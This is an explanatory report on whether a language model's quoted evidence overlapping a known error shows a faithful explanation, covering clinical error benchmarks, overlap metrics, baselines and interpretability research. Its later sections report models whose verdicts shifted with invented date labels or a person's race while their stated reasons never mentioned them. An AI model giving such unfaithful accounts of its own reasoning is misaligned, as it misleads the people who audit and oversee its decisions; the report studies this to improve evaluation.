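# Does overlap between a model's cited evidence and the true error show that its explanation is faithful?

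## What does it mean to cite the right evidence, and what does it mean to be faithful?

When a language model checks a document for mistakes, it gives a verdict on whether there is an error and often has to quote the passage containing it. Researchers who already know where the error is can grade the quotation by how much it overlaps that passage. A high overlap score shows that the model cited the right evidence. The explanation is faithful if the model reached its verdict because of the passage it quoted, which overlap alone doesn't show.

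Suppose a clinical note names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection when the correct answer is *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model answers that the note contains an error and quotes the sentence with the wrong bacterium. A scorer marks the quotation correct because it matches the sentence known to be wrong. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) use this pair of bacteria to illustrate their scoring in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They prompt the model for four lines: a short exact quotation, a few sentences of analysis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and the verdict. They also instruct it to answer "no" if it cannot quote the exact words that are wrong. So every "yes" that follows the instructions comes with a quotation, regardless of how the model reached that verdict.

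The scorer knows where the error is because someone put it there. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing a single error. For most of them, annotators with medical backgrounds took a question from a medical board exam and wrote two versions of the patient's story, one with a wrong answer and one with the right answer. Medical students introduced errors by hand into 244 real hospital notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

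### Three sets of input parts

The error span, G, is the part of the input known to be wrong, here the sentence with the wrong bacterium. The cited evidence, C, is the part that the model quotes or marks as the reason for its verdict. R is the set of parts that the verdict relied on. A verdict relies on a part of the input if changing that part in a specified way would change the verdict. The change has to be specified because a verdict may change when the right bacterium is swapped in but not when the whole sentence is deleted, or the reverse.

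Overlap compares C with G. Faithfulness compares C with R. The two comparisons can come out in any combination:

| Does C match G? | Does C match R? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model quotes the wrong bacterium, and would clear the note if it named the right one. |
| Yes | No | The model quotes the wrong bacterium, but would answer "error" whichever bacterium the note named. |
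| No | Yes | The model quotes a harmless dosage, and its verdict really does turn on that dosage. |
| No | No | The model quotes a harmless dosage, and its verdict turns on something else, or on nothing in the note. |

A model that answers "error" to every note has an empty R, since no edit to the note would change the verdict. It can still quote the erroneous sentence every time and earn a perfect overlap score. Zhang and Beheshti found similar behavior in models that often cited the erroneous sentence but then flagged the corrected note too.

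Localization means pointing to where the error is, regardless of the verdict or how the location was chosen. Sometimes a fairly shallow cue is enough. *MedGuards* (2026), a system in which several model agents check clinical notes, has separate prompts for detecting an error and for locating it. The locating prompt includes a tip that the error is more likely to be in a concluding sentence, so an agent that follows the tip may find G partly from its position in the note.

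People can also get the verdict right and the location wrong. Two doctors did the MEDEC task on part of the test set. One gave the right verdict on 80% of notes but the right location on only 66%, where naming no sentence counts as right for a note without an error. The 14-point gap consists of notes on which the doctor correctly answered "error" but named the wrong sentence. The gap was 5 points for the other doctor and 23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models that Ben Abacha and colleagues tested.

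G rarely contains everything a good verdict should rely on. A bacterium is the wrong one only in light of the patient's symptoms and test results. When the students altered the hospital notes, each error had to contradict two other passages, so a reader who catches the error by reading the note closely has to use those passages too. A quotation of G alone can therefore locate the error perfectly and still leave out much of R.

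### Plausibility, faithfulness and why nobody sees R

The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on how researchers evaluate explanations of language-processing models. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A quotation can't fully meet that standard of faithfulness, because a reasoning process includes what the model did with the evidence, and a quotation can at most show which evidence the model used. For cited evidence, then, faithfulness means that C correctly reports R.

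An error span is a slightly different standard from human opinion, because if an annotator planted the error, the sentence is wrong whether or not a reader finds the quotation convincing. But Jacovi and Goldberg reject both as tests of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct answers for R. They reject gold labels because a method should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and because labels bring in a human view of what the model should have done.

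Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) tried something close to computing R in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. They looked for the smallest set of input words from which a model would still make the same prediction. Given a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict the word "constitutionality". But several different sets may be equally small, so there may be no single answer. Checking every set is also impractical, because a text of 100 words has about 10^30 subsets, so they used a greedy search that adds one word at a time. And a model may behave strangely on fragments, because it never saw such inputs in training. When GPT-2 was shown only the word "the" at a position other than the first, it predicted another "the". A model's verdict on a note with most of its words removed may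 therefore reveal little about how it reached its verdict on the whole note.

Treating R as a set is a simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explaining a verdict by marking parts of the input assumes the parts contribute independently of each other. In the clinical note, they do not. Sun (2026) similarly observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that in fact-checking, a name in the claim matters because the same name appears in the evidence, and marking single words misses this link.

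*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the explanations that language models write for their own answers, in part because the same model can give a different answer and explanation when run again on the same input. Even deleting a comma can change the output. This is a serious objection to any test that makes one edit and checks one new verdict. It seems less serious for a test that repeats its runs and includes harmless edits for comparison, although such a test has to measure reliance by how often the verdict changes.

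One design guarantees that R falls within C. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020), an extractor picks out a snippet and a separate classifier receives only that snippet, so whatever the classifier relied on must lie inside it. A model that reads a whole clinical note and then quotes from it has no such guarantee, so evidence about its R is always indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input, instead of expecting a yes or no.

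### Three kinds of pointing

"The model pointed at the error" can mean three things. The model may have written a quotation, which it generates word by word like the rest of its answer. A researcher may have run an attribution method, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Sun lists several families of these methods. Some delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes, while others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the word's internal representation. Or the researcher may have read the attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how much each position draws on the others.

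All three yield a selection of input words, so the same formula can score them all. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, using five models and three datasets in which people had marked the decisive words. One item pairs "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with a statement that ten children are playing. People marked "five" and "ten", GPT-4 Turbo gave "children" and "ten", and Llama-3-8B gave "children" and "playing".

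Further training on this task raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy considerably. Agreement between its prompted word lists and the human marks fell from 43 to 30 on a 100-point scale, while agreement between a gradient-based attribution and the same marks rose from 45 to 49. The two scores moved in opposite directions even though the model and the marks were the same in both comparisons, so one score is a poor guide to the other.

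Which kind comes closer to R is also unsettled. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the selected words, checked whether the predictions changed, and concluded that attribution methods were more faithful than prompted selections. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) also used masking, but found that the models' own selections were better at identifying the few words that mattered most. Jain and colleagues explain that by the time a network computes most of its attention weights, the representation at each position may already carry information from every other position, so a large weight on the bacterium's name may partly reflect the patient's fever.

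Vocabulary can make a claim about what a model quotes sound like a claim about how it works internally. Zhang and Beheshti write that a model "attends to" the error sentence, but they infer this from what it quotes and did not inspect any internal weights. They are careful to describe their procedure as a diagnostic of localization, not a test of comprehension.

### How human marks became the yardstick

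The practice of scoring explanations against marked evidence comes from work on text and images. In text, annotators were highlighting the passages that supported their labels by 2007, at first to help train classifiers. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used such annotations to test a model. Its system selected words from beer reviews and predicted ratings from those words alone. For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words fell in sentences that annotators had labeled as about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model and 38% for an older linear classifier.

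The image version is the "pointing game", which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The researcher gives the method the name of an object in the picture, takes the brightest point on the resulting heat map, and counts a hit if that point lies on the object. The game deliberately ignores whether the classifier would have recognized the object. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which presented another heat-map method, adopted the game but noted that it measures only precision. It also gave credit when a method correctly rejected an object that was not in the picture.

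In two of the misses reported in the original paper, the map for "sink" highlighted a faucet and the map for "skis" highlighted the poles. Zhang and colleagues count these as failures and attribute them to the objects usually appearing together. But if the classifier did use faucets to recognize sinks, the score penalized a faithful map. Elsewhere in the same paper, a map for "father" mostly highlights a child, and they treat this as a discovery about what the classifier had learned.

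DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) made the practice standard for text with *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence. One of its agreement measures, intersection over union, comes from computer vision. They stated that agreement with human marks assesses plausibility and does not establish whether the model relied on the marked words, and they proposed separate measures of faithfulness based on removing or isolating the evidence. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) kept this distinction in *UNIREX*, which trains systems to do well on both, using similarity to human marks to measure plausibility. In one of their designs, the network that learns to imitate the marks is entirely separate from the network that makes the prediction, so high agreement with the marks mainly shows that the first network learned to imitate them.

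### The reviewer and the auditor

Medical benchmarks now routinely score whether a model locates the error. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes the MEDEC task of identifying the erroneous sentence. *MedErrBench* (2026) makes localization a separate task and defines it at the sentence level, because clinicians typically review notes sentence by sentence.

A clinician who reviews flagged notes wants to know where to look. C should therefore match G, but R hardly matters, because if the model quotes the bacterium that the note gets wrong, the clinician can check it without knowing what produced the flag. Overlap is close to the right measure for this purpose, although it does not count the time clinicians lose on correct notes that the model flags.

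An auditor wants to know why the model decided as it did, perhaps to check whether its verdicts depend on a patient's gender or on some habit of phrasing. For this purpose, a good quotation can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws a parallel with people, who can give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome. The paper would credit a model that writes a plausible rationale with generating a rationale, but not with explaining the decision until there is evidence of what the decision came from. The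 auditor of the clinical note therefore needs evidence about R, which a match between C and G does not supply.

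## How is overlap scored, and what must a score beat?

An overlap score compares the cited evidence, C, with the error span, G, and most scores do this by counting words. Let |C| and |G| be the number of words in each, |C ∩ G| the number that lie in both, and |C ∪ G| the number that lie in at least one of them. Four formulas cover most of what researchers report:

- Precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|, the share of the citation that falls inside the error span.
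- Recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the error span that the citation includes.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2|C ∩ G| / (|C| + |G|).
- Intersection over union (IoU) = |C ∩ G| / |C ∪ G|.

Suppose a 120-word clinical note contains one wrong sentence of 12 words. A model could quote 4 words of that sentence, the whole sentence, or the whole note.

| | 4 words of the sentence | The whole sentence | The whole note |
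|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Does C lie inside G? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does G lie inside C? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do C and G share a word? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

F1 and IoU rank the three citations in the same order, as they always do, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1) for any single citation. But their averages can rank models differently. Suppose one model gets an F1 of 0.5 on each of two notes, while another gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Both models average 0.5 on F1, but on IoU the first averages 0.33 and the second 0.50.

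Both scores rather understate how useful the four-word quotation can be. If those four words name the wrong bacterium, a clinician can check the flag without the missing eight words.

### Rules that count hits

Researchers often want a yes or no for each citation so that they can report the share of errors a model found. One way is to set a minimum IoU. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can find errors in scientific answers, requires an IoU of at least 0.5, equivalent to an F1 of at least two thirds. The four-word quotation would count as a miss under this threshold.

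Overlap can also be scored by whether one text contains the other. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) propose a containment score for research on hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce. It takes the share of cited spans that lie entirely inside an error span and the share of error spans that contain at least one cited span, then combines them as F1 combines precision and recall. The four-word quotation scores 1 and the whole note scores 0. If the citation instead had to contain the error, the whole note would pass and the quotation would fail.

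A rule that accepts containment in either direction counts a hit whether the cited evidence contains the true error or the error contains the evidence. A rule that requires only a shared word also counts both cases as hits. Zhang and Beheshti count a hit for substring containment or at least 60% word coverage, but they do not specify which text has to cover the other.

Containment does not measure how much of the error the citation recovers. Belikova and Rykov tested the extreme case, a citation of one character inside each error span. It scored a perfect 1.000 on containment but only 0.031 on IoU. They recommend reporting containment with a score that measures extent.

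Scoring in the other direction, by whether the citation contains the true evidence, has the opposite weakness, because a long citation will contain almost anything. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages such as one that mentions Japan, digresses about a dream, and then leads up to the name of the capital. They compared seven methods of picking out the words behind the prediction. Every method's selection included the key word ("Japan" here) at least 99% of the time, so containment did not distinguish the methods. But their own search left out the digression entirely in 43% of cases, and no other method did so in more than 13%.

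Belikova and Rykov require coverage on both sides, using a rule they adapted from the detection of text in images. For a single citation and a single error span, the citation must cover at least 80% of the error span, and the error span must cover at least 40% of the citation. The four-word quotation fails the first condition, and the whole note fails the second.

Each of these rules is defensible for some purpose, but a hit rate means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, a single prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each.

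### Why larger units hit more often by chance

The simplest baseline is to cite everything. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes two baselines from *Mu-SHROOM*, a 2025 competition in which teams marked the hallucinated parts of model answers. One marks every character and the other marks none. The IoU of marking everything is the share of the text that is wrong, which is 0.10 for the 120-word note but 0.60 for a short answer that is 60% wrong. An average IoU of 0.5 would therefore be well above this baseline on the notes and below it on the answers.

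For hit rates, the size of the cited unit matters most. Suppose G is only the two-word name of the bacterium. A program that picks one of the note's 120 words at random will hit the name less than 2% of the time. If it picks one of the note's ten sentences at random, its hit rate rises to 10%. The rate is 25% if it picks one of four paragraphs, and 100% if it returns the whole note.

The same thing happens with quotations that don't follow sentence boundaries. If a quotation of L words is placed at random in a text of n words, and the error span has g words and isn't too close to either end, the chance that the two overlap is (L + g − 1) / (n − L + 1). With the 12-word error sentence in the 120-word note, a 4-word quotation overlaps the error 13% of the time and a 30-word quotation 45% of the time. A model that quotes at length will therefore look better at locating errors than one that quotes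 briefly, at least when any overlap counts as a hit.

Under F1 and IoU, selecting more words can instead lower the score. Vafa and colleagues also compared their seven methods with words that people had marked. The selections from their own search averaged 18 words and had an IoU of 0.25, while those from one attention-based method averaged 74 words and had an IoU of 0.11. Much of the final gap came from when each method stopped adding words. When each had chosen only five words, a different attention-based method scored higher than their search on both F1 and IoU.

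### MedHal-Loc

*MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that corrects for unit size. It addresses the common claim that a medical hallucination detector is explainable by design if it breaks a text into small pieces and checks each one. Nobody had checked whether the pieces such detectors flag are the ones that are wrong.

A language model inserted exactly one error into each of a set of medical statements that the evidence supports, and the location of each error was recorded. This gave 300 statements, 75 for each of four kinds of error: a swapped entity, an altered relation, a wrong mechanism, and an invented fact such as a median survival of 27 months.

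Each detector divides statement i into k_i units, which may be sentences, clauses or something else, and ranks them by how suspicious they are. A unit hits if it shares at least one content word with the error span. A content word has at least four letters and isn't a common function word. Let m_i be the number of units that hit. Then, averaging over the N statements:

- Coverage is the share of statements with m_i ≥ 1, meaning that at least one unit hits.
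- Hit@1 is the share of statements in which the top-ranked unit hits.
- Hit@3 is the share in which at least one of the top three units hits.
- The random baseline is the average of m_i / k_i, the chance that a randomly chosen unit hits. It counts as 0 for a statement with no units.
- Lift is hit@1 minus the random baseline.

Coverage limits the other two hit rates because a detector cannot rank an error first if none of its units overlaps the error. Five statements were excluded because no word in their error span passed the content-word filter, leaving 295 statements.

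The matching rule is very lenient. It compares words and ignores position, so a unit elsewhere in the statement counts as a hit if it repeats a word from the error. For example, if the error is an invented survival time, a correct clause that mentions "survival" counts. The random baseline uses the same rule, so its hit rate rises too, which is a good reason to look at the lift over that baseline instead of the raw hit rate.

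Three of the detectors rank all their units. *SelfCheckGPT* checks each sentence of a statement for disagreement with other answers sampled from a model. A simpler detector splits the statement into clauses and uses an entailment model to judge whether each clause follows from the evidence. The third, AdaTriple, is a knowledge-graph pipeline that Chen and colleagues developed earlier. It converts the statement into triples of subject, relation and object, links the entities to a medical database, and checks each triple.

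| Detector | Unit | Coverage | Hit@1 | Random baseline | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 100% | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| Entailment | Clause | 99.7% | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 59.3% | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 |

SelfCheckGPT has by far the highest raw hit rate, but a random sentence would hit more than two thirds of the time. The entailment detector has a larger lift than SelfCheckGPT, and both lifts are more than five times the standard error of the hit rate. AdaTriple's lift is only 1.2 times its standard error, so the data are compatible with little or no ability to locate errors.

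A fourth detector, *FAVA*, is a language model trained to mark false passages. It marked something in 85% of statements, and a marked passage overlapped the error in 55.3% of all statements, compared with about 18.8% for marking at random. This gap is the largest in the study, but it isn't quite comparable with the others because FAVA doesn't rank its passages and any marked passage could count.

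A high baseline leaves less room for improvement, so Chen and colleagues' claim that lift makes detectors with different units directly comparable seems too strong. SelfCheckGPT, the sentence-level detector, gained about 40% of a possible 31 points over chance, while the entailment detector gained 35% of a possible 58. On this measure, SelfCheckGPT is slightly better. Lift shows whether a detector beats chance at its own unit size, but not which of two detectors with different units is better.

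Hit@3 also needs a baseline, and the study doesn't give one. SelfCheckGPT reached 99.7% and the entailment detector 95.6%, but random choice can also score high. If a statement has five clauses and two of them share a word with the error, three clauses chosen at random will include at least one of those two 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute AdaTriple's poor result to low coverage. Their pipeline extracted no triple for a statement in which "Norway" was the error, and for altered relations only 44% of errors appeared in any triple. Wrong mechanisms had the best coverage, at 79%, and the largest lift, at 6.8 points, although this was still not significant. However, coverage can't be the whole explanation, because it would have allowed a lift of 23 points and AdaTriple got 3. The ranking was also weak. Among statements where some triple overlapped the error, a random triple would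 overlap it 61% of the time, and the top-ranked one did so 66% of the time.

AdaTriple nevertheless did about as well as its rivals at deciding whether a text contains a hallucination. A version of it averaged a detection F1 of 0.609 over five other datasets, second only to SelfCheckGPT at 0.611. (Detection F1 uses the same formula but counts correct and incorrect verdicts instead of words.) Chen and colleagues conclude that detecting errors and locating them are separate abilities. The result shows that a method can rank well on detection F1 and still locate errors poorly. It is weaker evidence that AdaTriple detects errors well, because flagging every text would score 0.667 on a dataset where half the texts contain errors.

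They call their measure "localization faithfulness", but they don't test what the detector's verdict relied on, so in this report's terms they measure only localization.

### When the error span is itself in doubt

All of this assumes that G is correct. It nearly always is when researchers insert the error themselves, but it is less likely to be correct for errors that models make on their own.

Chen and colleagues also collected 40 natural hallucinations and had three language models mark the wrong passage in each. The models agreed closely, with an average pairwise F1 of 0.87. A human expert then reviewed 18 of the marked spans and accepted only one fully and another partly. Most of these hallucinations reversed the source's conclusion. One was the claim that the type of tibial component in a knee implant has no significant effect on alignment and that the design of the femoral component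 matters instead. The source concluded the opposite, and no particular phrase contains the error. Chen and colleagues did not use these spans for scoring. Only one expert reviewed them, but the result suggests that agreement between models does not prove a span is right.

Even when people agree on what is wrong, they may mark different amounts of text. If a source says that a mushroom grows in China and a model writes "northern China", one annotator might mark "northern" and another might mark both words. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English answers from *Mu-SHROOM*, each marked by several people. In 22.3% of the pairs of annotators who marked different text in the same answer, one person's spans lay inside the other's.

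They also scored each annotator against the majority of the others, as if that person were a model. The average IoU was 0.561 and the average F1, counted in characters, was 0.653. F1 was only 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A model with an IoU of 0.56 would therefore do about as well as a person on this data. When they instead scored the same human annotations against every character that anyone else had marked, IoU fell to 0.462 but the containment score rose from 0.410 to 0.750.

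The competition handled this disagreement by keeping two versions of G. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that text received a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators marked it, and a "soft" label if at least one did. The organizers scored predictions against the hard labels by IoU and against the soft labels by correlation.

*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) found similar difficulties in long answers. Two people labeled 100 answers and agreed on about 80% of characters. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An automatic labeling system matched the reconciled human labels with an F1 of 0.867 by sentence but only 0.569 by span. The system usually found the sentence containing an error but was much less reliable at finding the exact words, so the choice of unit alone changed the score by about 30 points.

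Experts may also reject the whole style of an extracted explanation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and used two automatic methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. A legal expert read the passages from ten cases with a violation and judged whether they supported that finding and were sufficient to reach it. The passages met neither criterion in nine cases for one method and seven for the other. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based".

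The disagreement in that study was mainly between an expert and the methods. In an earlier training round, several experts judged individual passages from five cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 for one method's passages and 0.53 for the other's.

A second expert, who marked passages by hand, preferred whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them. The expert's passages averaged about 44 tokens (words or pieces of words), while one of the methods produced fragments of about 13. Even a fragment entirely inside one of the expert's passages would have an IoU of only about 0.3. A low score would partly reflect how lawyers like to mark text, and it wouldn't show that the extracted passages were unfaithful. Removing the other method's passages lowered the classifier's confidence considerably more than removing randomly chosen ones did, so the classifier apparently used text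 that the expert found unconvincing.

### Some errors are easier to hit than others

*ReFACT* shows how much the kind of error can matter. Wang and colleagues took answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a language model add errors by negating a claim or replacing a term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". People checked the results and kept 1,001. The models being tested then had to quote the error, and a quote counted as correct if its IoU with the true error was at least 0.5.

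| Model | Negated claims located | Replaced terms located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 7% |

These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. The error span was a whole sentence for negations but only the term itself for replacements, which may explain part of the gap between the columns. A model that always quotes the full sentence would get a perfect IoU on negations and fail on replacements. When the error is "your RNA", for example, a citation longer than four words cannot reach an IoU of 0.5. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest another reason for the gap, that negations are easier to spot from their grammar while replaced terms require deeper understanding.

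Some models seem to have failed in this way. GPT-4o-mini located only 7% of replaced terms, but its average IoU on them was 0.20. Its correct answers can account for at most 0.07 of that average. If both figures come from the same quotations, roughly a quarter or more of its answers must have overlapped the error without reaching the cut-off. Scoring the replaced terms by sentence as well would show how much of the gap is due to unit size.

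Most wrong quotations, however, missed the error entirely rather than marking its boundaries loosely. Wang and colleagues analyzed 5,826 wrong quotations from all their models and found that 90.6% did not overlap the error by even one character. About 61% were unrelated to it in meaning. Models often quoted a prominent technical term or scientific-sounding phrase from the answer.

### Harder baselines than a random pick

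If the people who build a test create errors mostly by replacing diagnoses, drugs and bacteria, a program that quotes any sentence naming a bacterium will beat a random choice of sentence, even without checking whether the bacterium is the right one. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that some hits in their own study may come from the prominence of such terms. A program can also beat random choice by using a sentence's position, as with the *MedGuards* tip about concluding sentences.

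A score should at least beat the random baseline. A more demanding comparison would be a simple rule that returns units of the same size, such as always citing the last sentence or the one with the most medical terms. An even better test is to run the same model on the clean twin, the note with the error corrected, and see whether it cites the same sentence.

A good score shows that a model points at errors more often than chance would, provided that the matching rule is stated, the baseline uses the same unit size, and people accept the error spans. The entailment detector in *MedHal-Loc* easily passes this test. But all 295 statements contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether the detector would still have ranked the same clause first once its error was corrected. It also doesn't show whether a verdict on the statement would have depended on that clause.

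## When can overlap say anything about faithfulness?

An overlap score compares C with G, while faithfulness depends on how C compares with R. To get from one to the other, a reader has to argue in three steps:

1. C is close to G, which the overlap score measures.
2. G is close to R, meaning that the model relied on the true error.
3. So C is close to R, and the citation is faithful.

The argument is valid, but the overlap score doesn't support its second step, that the model relied on the true error. Anyone who takes a high score as proof of faithfulness has assumed what they needed to show.

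The triangle inequality shows how much depends on that step. Let the distance between two sets be 1 minus their IoU. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from C to R is at most the sum of the distances from C to G and from G to R, and at least the difference between them. Suppose C and G have an IoU of 0.9. If G and R also have an IoU of 0.9, then C and R must have an IoU of at least 0.8. But if R doesn't overlap G at all, C and R can have an IoU of at most 0.1. So the same score of 0.9 between C and G means the citation is fairly faithful in the first case and unfaithful in the second. A low score is just as ambiguous, because the model may have based its verdict on what it quoted instead of on the error.

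### Four detectors and 100 pairs of notes

Suppose a test has 100 clinical notes, each with one sentence that gives a wrong diagnosis, and a copy of each note without the error. In all 200 texts, the first sentence gives the date of the visit in an unusual format. Suppose also that four detectors flag all 100 notes with errors, but for different reasons.

| Detector | The verdict relies on | It cites | Citations that hit the error | Is the citation faithful? | Clean twins flagged |
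|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detector | The wrong diagnosis | The diagnosis sentence | 100 of 100 | Yes | 0 of 100 |
| Disguised date detector | The date style | The diagnosis sentence | 100 of 100 | No | 100 of 100 |
| Open date detector | The date style | The date | 0 of 100 | Yes | 100 of 100 |
| Diagnosis detector | The presence of any diagnosis sentence | The diagnosis sentence | 100 of 100 | Yes about the place, no about the reason | 100 of 100 |

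Three of the detectors get a perfect overlap score, although only the error detector distinguishes wrong diagnoses from right ones. The open date detector scores zero, but an auditor would immediately see from its citations what is wrong with it.

Only the error detector flags a note and clears its clean twin. The correction must have changed its verdict, because nothing else differs between the two texts. The other three detectors flag every twin, which shows only that their verdicts did not depend on the error. Further edits are needed to find out what they did depend on. Both date detectors would clear the note if someone retyped the date in the usual style, and the diagnosis detector would clear it if someone deleted the diagnosis sentence.

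The diagnosis detector's verdict relies on the cited sentence if the specified change is deletion, but not if it is correction. Its quotation therefore correctly reports where the verdict came from. But a user who sees a sentence quoted as an error will assume that the detector flagged the note because the sentence is wrong, when it would have flagged the note even if the sentence were correct. The user can't tell this from the quotation, because the error detector would print the same words. Correcting the diagnosis does show the difference, because it removes only the mistake and leaves the sentence in place, and the diagnosis detector still flags the note.

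Zhang and Beheshti's models often quoted the erroneous sentence and then flagged the corrected note too, so they could resemble either the disguised date detector or the diagnosis detector. A real model may also behave differently from note to note, so perfect overlap on 100 notes could come from any mixture of the three detectors that cite the diagnosis. If the model clears 30 of the corrected twins, and would give the same verdicts on a second run, then its verdict depended on the error in those 30 notes.

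This reasoning holds only if the twins differ in nothing but the error. If the person who inserted the wrong diagnoses also retyped the dates, only the erroneous notes would have the unusual date style. Both date detectors would then flag none of the twins and look as good as the error detector.

### Verdicts that depend on an unmentioned label

The disguised date detector has a fairly close counterpart in language models that judge other models' writing. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped only the labels. A judge that relied only on the texts' quality would have chosen the same text both times.

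The experiment used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. On the factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and also never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B shifted by about the same amount on both sets, 32 and 29 points, but mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for the factual answers and only 5% for the creative texts. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

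The mention rates also need a baseline. If a judge mentioned the dates in exactly those cases where the dates decided its verdict, a 32-point shift would imply mentions in at least 32% of its reasons. A rate of zero is therefore clearly too low, but 57% isn't obviously so. A mention also doesn't prove that the model is reporting its reliance on a date, because it may mention a date it didn't use.

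*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can misstate what a decision relied on. A "critical omission" leaves out something that affected the decision. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction of a person's income when researchers varied race or marital status, but its explanation mentioned neither. A "spurious attribution" credits something that had no effect. The disguised date detector makes both mistakes and still gets a perfect overlap score.

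### The first "logic trap"

Researchers had noticed the gap between G and R in older models. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, set out several errors of reasoning in the way their field tested attribution methods. The first is to treat human explanations as the correct answers, because a network may decide in a different way from a person. (Their second trap concerns tests that change the marked words and watch the prediction.)

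They demonstrated the first trap on *RACE*, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension test. One question asks about the author's attitude to some industry awards and offers "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". They trained a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. For most of these answers, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

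When the question was removed, the model kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. So for about 45% of all items, it answered correctly and would have done so without seeing the question. A person justifying such an answer would mark the question and the words in the passage that settle it. A faithful explanation of the model's answer might mark neither, so it would be unfair to count low overlap with human marks against it.

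The experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the question when it was present. Two parts of the input may each be enough to produce the answer, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that removal tests mishandle such cases, because whichever part the researcher removes first will look useless. Still, under the specific change that Ju and colleagues made, these answers did not rely on the question, which shows that correct answers can come from something other than what a person would use.

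### When agreement with people is some evidence

Ju and colleagues see some value in comparing a method's output with human marks. Many attribution methods use no human explanations and work only from the model, by deleting words or computing gradients. If the words these methods pick out match the words that people marked, the match plausibly comes from the model's own reasoning. But a mismatch doesn't show that a method is unfaithful, because the model may have used something odd. Ju and colleagues also reject using the degree of agreement to rank methods.

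Zhou, Booth and colleagues are stricter. Like DeYoung and colleagues, they hold that agreement supports only plausibility. *AttributionLab* (2023), which deals with images, warns of confirmation bias. A person may accept a heat map because it highlights the object they would look at, even if the network used something else.

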